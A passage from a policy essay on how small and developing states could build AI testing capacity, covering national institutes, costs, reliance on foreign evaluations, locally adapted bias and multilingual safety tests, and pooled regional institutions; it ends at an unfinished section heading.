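Kenya belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes but has no comparable institute of its own. In 2025 it joined Singapore, Japan, Britain and others in testing language models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute or office anywhere in Africa. Only 26.8 percent of the states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability.

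Unlike most African governments, Kenya's has estimated the cost of its AI strategy, at 152 billion shillings over five years, or about 30 billion a year. Paul Kimumwe, writing for the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, found no dedicated money for it in the 2026/27 budget. The whole technology sector received 8.6 billion shillings, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online.

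Brazil has committed about $4.25 billion to its national AI plan through 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard calculate that less than half of one percent goes to oversight and governance. That could still be as much as $21 million, far more than India has set aside. Brazil's main plan for enforcement is its AI bill, which the legislature had not enacted by spring 2026. The bill's provisions for accrediting assessors have no legal force until it is enacted.

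Rwanda and Ethiopia have divided the work among several bodies. Rwanda's policy gives implementation to a Responsible AI office in the technology ministry, ethical guidelines to the utilities regulator, and data protection to the cybersecurity authority. Ethiopia has an AI institute for standards and training, while the health ministry and the national bank cover AI in their own fields. Kimumwe expects this division to make the policies hard to carry out. The division could also help, because a bank supervisor already understands lending, but someone would still have to supply people who can test a model.

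Universities have published more tests than these government bodies. GobLab, at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, has worked with agencies since 2021 to assess more than a dozen models in public use for bias and transparency, and it publishes summaries. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta. The laboratory reconstructed the system from the published method, without the developers' help, and found contaminated training data. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in the Global South over ten years, so a handful of university teams account for much of the record.

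### Training, secondments and readiness assessments

Foreign governments, international organisations and charities try to speed up this work with technical assistance. In a secondment, an experienced tester works temporarily inside another country's agency and trains its staff. Dias recommends this but gives no example of an AI safety institute doing it. Training courses are more common. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, trained directorate-level officials in Indonesia for two days on safety and governance frameworks, and the senior managers who carry out AI policy for four days on frontier risks, bias and practical tools.

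Four days of training can teach a manager what to ask of a supplier, but it is too short to train the manager as a tester. Dias describes what the courses covered and concludes that such partnerships are essential, but doesn't measure what the officials did differently afterwards. A useful evaluation would check, a year later, how many systems the trained officials had examined and whether any supplier had changed a product as a result.

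Readiness assessments measure a country's laws, skills and infrastructure so that its government can see what is missing. The OECD has built a related toolkit that maps a government's AI policies and suggests examples from elsewhere. It worked on the toolkit with Southeast Asian officials at workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials, who already had principles, wanted help with choosing and ordering priorities and coordinating ministries. Such an assessment can show a minister which office to fund first, but, like the readiness indices, it does not test any AI system.

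Practice on real systems seems more promising. In 2025 Singapore paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. In one pairing, a Canadian and Swedish firm tested a Taiwanese company's hiring tool and had to adapt international standards to Southeast Asian requirements. Eticas took a similar approach in thirteen light assessments with GIZ, the German development agency. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors recommended balancing men and women better in the training data and removing farmers' names before any release. Eticas and GIZ published the method as an open guide, so other teams can apply it without developing their own. Galdon Clavell and Magaard judge the programme a success, but they are reviewing their own work, and they concede that the fixes depended on each team's commitment and resources.

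### What open weights let a local tester do

A tester who can download a model controls the conditions of the test, while a subscriber to a closed chatbot has almost none of this control. Nobody can withdraw the tester's access halfway through or replace the model with a new version. Medical records used in the test can stay on a computer inside the country, which avoids the legal problems of sending personal data abroad. The tester can also look at the model's internal signals, run it without its usual safety instructions, or train it further on a local language and measure what changes.

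A state that relies on a foreign company's closed model for testing can lose access to it, as India did in 2026. According to Aryan (2026) in *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*, Anthropic gave several Indian agencies access to Claude Mythos, but the access stopped when the United States restricted foreigners' use of the model. CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, turned to models that officials estimate have 60 to 70 percent of the strongest models' capability. Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate* reports that CERT-In has used its own test platform and open-source models to find weaknesses in the systems of large public companies. Defenders with a weaker model could still miss a flaw that an attacker with Mythos would find, but India kept a working team and fixed some weaknesses while it negotiated for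 access.

Computing power limits the size of the model a state can examine. A model usually needs about two bytes of memory per parameter, so one with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes and fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. One with a trillion parameters takes 2,000 gigabytes, or at least 25 such chips, not counting working memory. Renting four of Google's most powerful eight-chip machines would cost about $350 an hour, or $14,000 for forty hours of testing. A small regulator could afford that once or twice a year if its data could legally leave the country.

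Open weights solve only part of the problem. The developer usually keeps the training data, so a tester still can't be sure whom the model learned from. A company may also have added instructions, filters and extra training before putting the model into a product, and Dias stresses that tests of the bare model miss risks introduced at this stage. Anyone can make a harmful variant, and the original developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The islander whose loan application fails benefits from an open model only if the lender's vendor built its system on one. Many credit-scoring systems are small private formulas that outsiders cannot download.

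### Who will pay, and who will stay

Dias accepts that the poorest countries will deal with hunger and ethnic violence before they fund AI testing, and notes that many governments also fear that checks will slow the spread of AI. These concerns are a strong argument against a large new institute in a country that uses little AI, but a weaker one where the government is already buying AI for hospitals, schools and welfare offices, because a check costs little compared with the system it examines.

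Galdon Clavell and Magaard go further and argue that money for checks matters more than capacity. They say skilled auditors appear when someone with influence requires audits and pays for them. Britain has 524 firms that sell AI assurance, and one of Dias's interviewees says that the companies in the Global South that buy it mostly have foreign clients, whose home laws demand it. Development agencies and foundations spend an estimated $350 million to $600 million a year on AI in poorer countries, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of none that requires an independent evaluation as a condition of funding. One percent of that spending, $3.5 million to $6 million, would pay for roughly 90 to 150 light checks of systems in use each year at $40,000 each, compared with fewer than twenty checks published in a decade.

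There is a good case for making evaluation a condition of grants, but states would still need skilled officials. Funders commissioned audits of a child-welfare model and a job-matching system in Latin America, and neither report was published. A regulator that could demand the reports, and had staff able to understand them, could still have acted on them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves call state capacity the binding constraint when they discuss what happens after an AI system issues a warning.

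Certification bodies in many developing countries cannot easily fill the gap because they lack the money and staff to take on AI, and few people there understand ISO/IEC 42001 well. India's national accreditation body has only recently begun adapting its rules so that it can approve organisations to certify against the standard. If a government made certification compulsory before local certifiers were ready, its companies would have to use foreign ones.

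Trained staff may also leave. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad, and notes that companies in rich countries can offer higher pay and better equipment. The estimate covers only top researchers, so the share of ordinary auditors who leave may be smaller or larger. In CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* (2026), a survey of civil society groups, a Nigerian respondent described a "severe talent scarcity" and said the country lacked local experts who could audit closed AI systems.

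India complicates this explanation. It has the world's second-largest pool of highly skilled AI and data specialists, according to figures the government gave the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, yet its safety institute was still hiring its leaders twenty months after it was announced. The government had created few public jobs for these specialists, and it advertised the posts of director and general manager as temporary contracts.

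Short donor projects make this worse. Every evaluation in Eticas's record in the Global South depended on one-off funding from a development bank, aid agency or UN programme. When such a project ends, its local staff all lose their salaries at once, and the best of them can use their new skills to find work abroad. A donor could avoid some of this by paying salaries inside a public agency for five years and reducing its share as the government takes over.

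Funding can also limit what testers are willing to ask. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that funders readily support work on safety institutes and guardrails in India, but withdraw when researchers ask whether police or welfare offices need AI at all. Kimumwe describes African oversight bodies that answer to political appointees instead of parliament. A national institute under a ministry that promotes AI could have excellent engineers and still avoid asking whether a government system is needed.

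### How small a unit could be

Staff turnover gives one way to estimate the minimum size. Suppose that each tester has a 20 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that a given tester has left within three years is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

An office with one tester therefore has about an even chance of losing all its skill in that time. With four testers who leave independently, the chance that all have gone is 0.49 to the fourth power, or about 6 percent, so someone will very probably remain to train new recruits. An office is much safer with four testers on permanent contracts than with four on one donor grant, because the end of the grant would end all four jobs on the same day.

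Such a unit need not be very expensive. If each person costs $60,000 a year with overheads, a staff of four would cost $240,000. A hundred hours on an eight-chip machine would add about $9,000. Writing and checking 1,000 test questions in the local language, at an hour each and $20 an hour, would add $20,000, for a total of about $269,000 a year. If a check takes two people eight weeks, and the unit spends half its time on complaints, training and hearings, it could examine about five systems a year.

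That works out at more than $50,000 a check, so a government could buy the same checks from consultants for less. The permanent unit is worth the extra cost because it can also answer a complaint next week, examine a system again after an update and tell a minister whether a foreign report applies at home. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the UN scientific panel's work, that capacity depends on expertise, relevant data and effective institutions as well as computing power and the number of people trained.

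A unit of four could not test frontier models in any depth. A single new agent test, at the $275,000 estimated above, would use up its whole budget. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that the average national institute has $10 million and a few dozen staff. India allocates about $500,000 a year to safety, which is not quite enough for two small units and very little for its population, although its government could easily pay for a full institute.

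Even a modest unit would be expensive for the smallest states. In the World Bank's 14 client countries with fewer than 200,000 people, a unit costing $269,000 a year would cost at least $1.35 per resident, more than Britain spends per head on its own institute. A commentary for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that regional capacity may ultimately be worth more than isolated national institutes, and the cost per resident supports that view for these 14 countries. Most of them could still employ one or two people in an existing regulator who can read a test report, but the office would have to start again if those people resigned.

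## The case for relying on other states' checks

A state that cannot afford four testers can use the work of testers elsewhere. A frontier model has the same parameters in every country, so if a competent laboratory has already measured how well the model can attack a computer network, a second laboratory will learn little by repeating the test. Supporters of relying on foreign checks want small states to accept trusted results for properties that are the same everywhere and keep their few experts for domestic problems.

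Relying on other states' checks avoids duplicated work. The agent test priced earlier takes four engineers five months, or 20 months of expert work. If 190 states each built one, they would use 3,800 months, more than 300 working years, and spend about $52 million to learn roughly the same thing about one danger. Most of them could not find the engineers. Developers would also be unlikely to let 190 governments query a model with its safeguards switched off, and they would have good security reasons to refuse. Britain will not check whether a Pacific island lender turns down too many people from the outer islets. If the island's supervisor spends its time repeating a British cyber test, it has less time for local checks that no other state will do.

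### Routes for using foreign checks

A state can rely on another state's checks unilaterally, without a treaty. Its parliament first allows the regulator to consider foreign assessments, and the regulator lists the bodies it trusts. When a supplier applies, the regulator asks for the full foreign report as well as the verdict, and checks that the testers examined the same version with the same settings. It then looks for differences between the test conditions and local use, asks for more evidence on those points, and makes the decision itself. Medicines regulators do this routinely, but for AI the practice is still mostly informal. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes cyber tests that any official can read, but it doesn't approve or reject models, so officials abroad have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

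The check on settings matters a good deal for AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable responded appropriately in 94 percent of long conversations about suicide and self-harm on Anthropic's own website, where standing instructions guide it. The figure was 60 percent when testers reached the model directly without those instructions, as a business building its own product might. The margins of error were 7 and 14 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. A health ministry could read the first figure, buy a counselling app from a company that had added no comparable instructions, and get performance close to the second.

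A foreign assessment may also rest largely on the developer's own work. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share (Citizen Digital, *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*). Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable and Mythos itself, though it also brought in outside testers. The panel also found that more than 40 AI governance frameworks exist worldwide and that people rarely test whether they work (The Next Web, 2026). A regulator that relies on a foreign body therefore has to ask which tests that body ran itself.

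Under mutual recognition, two governments agree in advance to accept each other's tests or certificates. They usually negotiate one kind of product at a time, compare their legal requirements, name the testing bodies they trust and keep the right to challenge a body that does poor work. The EU has such agreements with Japan, Australia and New Zealand for goods including electrical and telecommunications equipment. For AI, mutual recognition is still mostly a legal possibility. Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessment bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of European assessors. A small state has little to offer in these negotiations because it has no laboratory whose results the other side could use. It can accept foreign certificates without an agreement, but its own software exporters would still have to pay for tests abroad.

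Private certification is already available. ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management, but does not certify companies against it. A company hires a certification body, whose auditors read its policies, interview its staff and sample its records. If satisfied, they normally issue a certificate for three years and return for yearly checks. A national accreditation body examines the certifiers, and since 2025 a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what certifiers of AI management must be able to do. Accreditation bodies in many countries recognise one another's work, so a certificate from one country can count in another. However, the certificate covers the company's procedures, not its product. The company also chooses and pays the certifier, and it can submit only one department for certification. A procurement officer on a small island can at least ask which part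 of the vendor the certificate covers and who accredited the certifier.

A small state may also benefit without doing anything, if developers apply a large market's rules everywhere. When the rules come from the EU, lawyers call this the Brussels effect. The effect should be strongest for requirements that affect training, because training a separate frontier model for each market would be very expensive, and weakest for notices, complaint procedures and settings, which a company can vary by country at little cost.

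Anthropic's practice shows how this can work. The company uses one compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and under it hires outside evaluators to test its models. It publishes the findings, which officials in Samoa can read as easily as those in Brussels. It is hard to tell how much of this the EU caused, because Anthropic published similar documents before these rules took effect. Publication also gives the Samoan officials information but no rights, whereas European authorities can hold a local company responsible, because an Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of Anthropic's general-purpose models in Europe. A credit-scoring vendor with no European customers has no reason to follow European rules.

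### Rebuilding a bias test for India

All of these routes depend on a result from one country holding in another. Bias is the best-documented case where it may not. Indian evaluators had to adapt the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), an American test of stereotypes, because it did not cover caste. One BBQ question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" because the text gives no clue. A second version adds enough information to answer the question. Anthropic was still using BBQ to measure bias in September 2026.

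Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, rebuilt the BBQ test for India. They collected stereotypes through an open online form, which drew 241 responses from all regions of the country, and kept only those that at least three people had mentioned. After adding others from published research and looking for evidence of each one in news or academic articles, they had 307. In the eight categories that the two tests share, they kept 164 of BBQ's 200 question templates unchanged, adapted 20 and dropped 16. They left out BBQ's questions about race. They wrote 139 new templates, 43 percent of the finished set, including 25 on caste and 41 on region. The finished test has 49,108 examples in each of eight languages, including English.

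Tomar and colleagues ran both tests in English on five families of open models, which separates the effect of Indian content from the effect of Indian languages. Bias was generally higher on the Indian test. Llama's bias score on disability, for example, rose from 0.11 to 0.33, where zero means no lean. Sarvam, an Indian model, had scores near zero on some of BBQ's questions but showed bias on the Indian version. Tomar and colleagues suspect that BBQ's questions were in Sarvam's training data. The models were small and are now old, and the two tests differ in construction as well as culture, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But a regulator who saw only the American scores would have thought these models fairer than they were.

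Results also depend on the scoring formula. The bias score that Tomar and colleagues took over from earlier work subtracts the number of times a model picks the non-stereotyped group from the number of times it picks the stereotyped one, and divides by the number of questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions whose correct answer is "unknown". Half ask who fits a stereotype and half ask who defies it. A thoroughly prejudiced model would pick the stereotyped group 500 times and the other group 500 times, which gives

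(500 − 500) / 1,000 = 0.

A model could look perfectly fair on the original measure even if all 1,000 of its answers agreed with the stereotype. Tomar and colleagues therefore added a measure of the share of answers that agree with the stereotype, on which this model scores (500 + 500) / 1,000 = 1, the worst possible result. An official who receives a foreign bias score needs to know which formula the testers used.

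Once somebody has done this work, others can reuse it. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), an open framework for testing language models, includes a bias module adapted from BBQ, an American test. Its 13 categories include caste, religion, tribal community and the urban-rural divide. Nepal, which has its own forms of caste discrimination, would probably find the Indian version a better starting point than the American original, though it would still have to check the templates.

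### Accuracy and safety in other languages

Models have generally done better in English than in languages with little written material online. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, on seven kinds of task. Every model scored higher in English than it did on average across African languages. The models also did better in languages with more available text, such as Zulu and Hausa, than in Wolof.

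Safety filters, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, show a similar pattern. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of filters for African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. Two of the best scored 98.56 and 97.26 out of 100 in English on a measure that combines the share of violations a filter catches with how often its alarms are right. The researchers warn that these English scores are misleading, because performance does not carry over to languages with little training data.

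Part of these gaps may come from the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, adapted many of its tasks from English datasets. When a model fails a translated question about American life, the question may be at fault. A translated foreign test therefore gives a state only a rough idea of how well a chatbot serves its residents, and for a better one it needs questions written by local people.

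The gap in knowledge also seems to be narrowing in the strongest models. Anthropic began to publish the difference in accuracy between English and several low-resource languages with Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.0 percent on a general knowledge exam in 42 languages, among them Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0 percent on an exam of Indian knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. These averages could hide a poor result in one language, since a model that scored 95 percent in 41 languages and 53 percent in the last one would also average 94. Exam questions also have little in common with everyday questions about a sick goat or a pension form. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* advises customers to test in whichever languages they plan to use.

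The UN's scientific panel returned to the subject in a brief of 20 November 2026. According to the UN Innovation Network, the panel found substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and safety protections that are easier to get around in some low-resource ones. The panel recommends no single path, but notes that test sets developed with native speakers let countries see how a system performs in their own setting. The brief deserves somewhat less weight than the panel's annual reports because thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its findings on language are, however, consistent with the separate studies of African and Indian languages.

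### The joint tests

The closest thing to a direct experiment on whether safety results carry over is one of the joint tests run by members of the international network of AI safety institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which took place in early 2025. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Canada and several other members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to manipulate the model into more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the models in every language, and native speakers from the institutes judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

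On average, 85.1 percent of one model's replies and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. For both models, every language scored within roughly 10 to 15 percent of English. Mandarin and Japanese also trailed English slightly, so the lag was not limited to low-resource languages. Protection against manipulation was the weakest category, especially outside English. In the privacy category, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and about 14 for the other.

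An overall average could hide differences between topics. The French team found a gap of only about one point between French and English across all the prompts, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points better in English on the manipulation prompts. A regulator in Senegal who relied on the English average would have been nearly right about overall performance in French but wrong about both of these topics.

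The exercise also tested whether another AI model could do the judging, which would save a small state most of the labour. The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on more than 5 percent of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. The Japanese team published its counts for 400 replies from one model. Human judges found 81 of them unacceptable, and the AI judge flagged only 41 of those. The AI judge rated about 90 percent of the replies acceptable, compared with about 80 percent for the human judges. That error is about as large as the difference between many pairs of languages, so a state cannot close the language gap by replacing its translators with an AI judge.

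Some questions had different implications in different countries. One prompt was about copying a poem by T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese replies, noted that his copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. The request was therefore harmless there, though it would break the law elsewhere, and no translator could have corrected the prompt without knowing Canadian law.

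*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder exercise on AI agents that the network ran in July 2025. Testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, on fraud and on leaks of personal information. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task or completed a harmless one without causing harm. The larger model passed 46 percent of tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent by language. The smaller one passed 23 percent on average, ranging from 14 to 35 percent. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only the larger model showed this advantage.

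The pass rate was low partly because the agents were clumsy, failing to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English. Chance also plays a part. With 156 tasks, the margin of error around a 46 percent pass rate is about 8 points either way, and the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. The judging was more troubling. Even the better of two AI judges disagreed with human judges on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues observe that the network tested Telugu and Hindi with no Indian institute among its members, so the people best placed to notice bad scoring in those languages had the least control over the scoring.

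The exercise provides little evidence about local fraud, although fraud was half its subject. The organisers took most of the tasks from public English-language datasets. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Adan and colleagues looked for joint exercises the network had published after July 2025 and found none, so the network offers no figures for the models people now use.

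### Which results carry over

The evidence supports reliance for some properties far better than for others.

| Property | Does a foreign result hold at home? | What a small state could add |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous scientific or hacking ability | Probably | A check that the model and version are the same |
| General knowledge | Mostly, in the strongest models and larger languages | A short exam in the local language |
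| Refusal of harmful requests | Partly, with large differences by topic | Native speakers to judge a sample of replies |
| Bias | Often not | Questions about local groups, and local records |
| Accuracy in one job, such as diagnosis | Often not | A trial on local patients or cases |
| Resistance to local fraud | Unknown, probably not | Tasks based on scams that local banks and police have seen |

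One careful laboratory can measure a model's dangerous abilities for every country. A criminal who wants help from a chatbot can write in whatever language the model handles best, and chemistry and computer networks work the same way everywhere, so the laboratory only needs to find the most the model can do in any language. In September, for example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a novel biological or chemical weapon. The company was somewhat uncertain about this, but a second test in Dzongkha would not reduce that uncertainty.

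A patient in Bhutan, by contrast, will describe her symptoms in her own language and needs the model to be accurate in it. Test scores from other countries can't establish this. Protections against misuse also have to work in every language a user might choose, not just English, so larger states have their own reason to want test results from countries with small languages.

Dias notes that tools for detecting AI-generated media have also failed to allow for conditions common in developing countries, such as poor-quality footage and a mix of languages. An election commission that bought a detector because it scored well for accuracy abroad could call a genuine but badly compressed video a fake. Toxicity tests can also miss local code words for hate speech.

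### A short test at home

These failures count against relying on a foreign result alone. Supporters of reliance can reply that a regulator should accept the foreign result for what the two countries have in common, then run a short, cheap local test of what is likely to differ. Suppose the health ministry on the island of 300,000 wants to check a medical chatbot that scored 94 percent abroad. Local nurses paid $20 an hour write 300 questions in the local language, at an hour each, for $6,000. Two nurses then judge each answer, at five minutes apiece, for another $1,000. The total of $7,000 is 2.5 percent of the cost of the agent test.

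If the chatbot scores 85 percent on the local questions, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 300) ≈ 0.04,

or four points either way. The nine-point drop is too large to be chance, and the ministry can ask the supplier to explain it or restrict the chatbot to simpler questions. Computing would add little to the bill. Adan and colleagues report that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips for one of its studies of speech recognition, which at the rental prices given earlier would cost around $220.

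A test of 300 answers can easily miss rare failures. Even if none of the answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent at the usual level of confidence, which would mean 500 dangerous answers a year over 50,000 questions. The ministry would therefore need to collect complaints and reread a sample of real conversations after launch.

A short test also can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Relying on another state's checks may reduce the number of experts a state needs from four to one or two, but someone still has to notice what the foreign report left out and decide what the 300 questions should cover.

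### How much local testing is enough

One of Dias's priorities for future work is to find out which testing tools work everywhere and which need substantial local adaptation. The joint exercises could not settle this because they tested two models at a time, mostly on translated prompts, and did not examine whether a regulator would have reached a different decision after a local test.

A study that did so would test about ten current models in 15 countries, several with low-resource languages. In each country, local people would write 1,000 questions in each of three areas, such as health advice, fairness between social groups, and fraud. Native speakers who did not know which model had answered would judge the replies. The organisers would set a pass mark for each area beforehand and record the verdict a regulator would reach from the full local test.

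For each model and country, they would then check how often the foreign result alone led to the same verdict as the full evidence. They would repeat this after adding 50, 100 and 300 of the local questions, drawn at random many times, and count the unsafe systems the regulator would approve and the sound ones it would reject. The result would be a curve for each area, showing how quickly the errors fall as the local test grows.

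Writing 45,000 questions at $20 each would cost $900,000. Having two people judge each of the 450,000 replies, at three minutes per judgment, would take 45,000 hours and add another $900,000 at $20 an hour. The total of $1.8 million is less than 3 percent of what Britain allocated to AI safety in 2025. The organisers could cut the cost considerably by judging only a sample of the replies.

The result would change what small states do. If 100 local questions gave the same verdict on health advice as a full test in 95 percent of cases, a regulator with two officials could check a dozen chatbots a year and rely on foreign testers for the rest. If fairness verdicts were still wrong in a quarter of cases after 300 questions, the regulator could not safely approve a lending or welfare system based on a foreign certificate, and its officials should spend most of their time checking those systems.

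## The case for pooled institutions and shared tools

Once somebody has built a test, copying it costs almost nothing. The agent test priced earlier costs $275,000 for one model. If twelve small states commission one test together and split the bill, each pays about $23,000. Adding the $7,000 check in its own language brings each state's total to about $30,000. Even if meetings, travel and translation doubled the shared part, each state would pay about $53,000.

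Supporters of pooling want states to jointly fund tools or an institution and decide together what to test. States that rely on another state's checks don't get that choice. Only Britain, for example, decides what its AI Security Institute examines. Members of a joint Caribbean laboratory could have it spend a year on fraud in creole languages.

Joint work can also produce evidence that a small state could not buy at any price. The island's banking supervisor found a ten-point gap in loan approvals with a margin of error of seven points, because only 200 islet residents had applied. Suppose that twelve islands of the same size have lenders using the same vendor's system. Each supervisor sends a joint office four numbers, the applications and approvals for each group, so no personal data cross a border. With 2,400 islet applicants and 45,600 others, the margin of error falls to

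1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 45,600 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,400) ≈ 0.02,

or two points. If the average gap is still ten points, the vendor can no longer blame chance. One lender could still be much worse than the average, so each supervisor would have to look at its own bank as well.

Pooling saves much less when most of the work is local. Suppose a fifth of the cost of a $40,000 check on a credit-scoring system goes to method and software, and the rest to work on one lender's records and staff. If twelve states share the cost of the method and software, each still pays about $32,700 per check.

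Governments and the UN have put forward eight designs, and only the first four are already at work.

| Design | Who runs it | Who pays | What a small state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Britain's AI Security Institute | Britain | Free test software |
| AI Verify and Project Moonshot | A Singaporean foundation | Singapore and member companies | Free test software |
| International network of institutes | Ten members, with Britain as coordinator | Each member, for its own staff | Published methods, and joint tests if it belongs |
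| UN-backed network of centres | 27 existing institutions | Mainly the host institutions | Training and advice |
| Regional bodies | Regional organisations | Members and partners | So far, mostly common policies |
| Paris repository | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Public test results and tools |
| Global fund | Proposed by the UN | No donors yet | Money for skills, data and computing |
| Regional GPU pools | Not yet decided | Governments, companies and charities, if they agree | Computing time |

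### Free test software

Inspect, which the British institute released in 2024, divides a test into three parts. A dataset holds the questions and the expected answers. A solver sends each question to the model, along with any extra instructions or tools. A scorer compares the reply with the expected answer, either by matching text or by using another model as a judge. An official can swap an English dataset for a Kiswahili one without changing the other parts, or test a different model by changing one name in the code.

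Singapore made its AI Verify toolkit free to all in 2023. It tests older kinds of AI, such as models that sort loan applicants, for fairness, robustness and how well people can explain their results. It also includes a checklist of a company's procedures. The toolkit runs on the company's own computers, so the data stays with the company, but a regulator has to watch the test or trust the company to run it honestly. Project Moonshot does a similar job for language models.

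This software saves a small regulator months of programming, but it does not give the regulator access to closed systems. The regulator must still find questions that suit the country and native speakers to judge the replies. A free tool also depends on its sponsor. If Britain stopped maintaining Inspect, its open licence would let anyone maintain a copy, but someone would have to pay the engineers.

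### The international network and the Paris repository

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a joint testing body for advanced models. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AISI (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

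Singapore is the only one of the network's nine member countries with fewer than ten million people, and it has some of the best testers in the world. Kenya is the only African member. A state outside the network can read the methods and results of the joint language tests, but it can't add its own language to them. The members have no shared laboratory. Each institute lends staff to an exercise, so a member without an institute, such as Kenya, contributes what its researchers can spare. The network's recent meetings, in San Diego and in Seoul in 2026, dealt mainly with the science of evaluation.

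On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed up to a wider form of sharing. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Four of these countries have fewer than ten million people. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed, but Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. Others may have joined since. Global Issues reported that on 20 November the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 17 states and 10 developers behind a call from the French president's summit. Three days later the president, Emmanuel Macron, put the figures at 18 leaders and 11 "AI leaders".

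The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository "could" include test methods, benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests. They set no date, budget or host, but they said the international network can help make results easier to compare and more accessible across regions, which makes it the natural host.

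The repository would be most useful to a regulator if each entry gave the exact model version, the standing instructions, the languages tested and the number of attempts. Without the instructions, a health ministry could not tell whether a safety score applied to the counselling app it wanted to buy. Entries should also include failed tests, since developers have an incentive to submit only their best results.

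The declaration adds little access to the models themselves. Developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that already refuses small regulators access could sign and continue to refuse.

### Regional bodies

Regional bodies could give small states a larger share of the decisions, but most have concentrated on policy so far. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and at a 2025 summit in Kigali, African leaders called for a $60 billion AI fund. Leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in October 2025 to set up an AI safety network. The network is more likely to share advice than to carry out inspections, because ASEAN's members decide by consensus and its earlier guide to AI governance is voluntary.

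The Caribbean's regional telecommunications union held its first AI forum in July 2026 and launched the report of an AI task force. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the union's deputy head, Nigel Cassimire, asking for "standards that fit our scale" and for training that keeps talent in the region. Craig Ramlal, who chairs the task force, argues that the islands' markets are small individually but large enough together for common AI policies. The organisers' list of expected recommendations covered policy, innovation and skills, but not a laboratory for testing AI systems.

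Such a laboratory would be affordable. If twelve states each paid $50,000 a year, the $600,000 would cover two of the four-person units costed earlier, with about $60,000 left over. Staff turnover would matter less. At the turnover assumed earlier, the chance that all eight testers leave within three years is about 0.3 percent, compared with 6 percent for a unit of four. The University of the West Indies, which co-organised the forum and serves many of the islands, could house it. Each island would still need somebody at home who could request tests and act on the results.

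### The Bridgetown proposals

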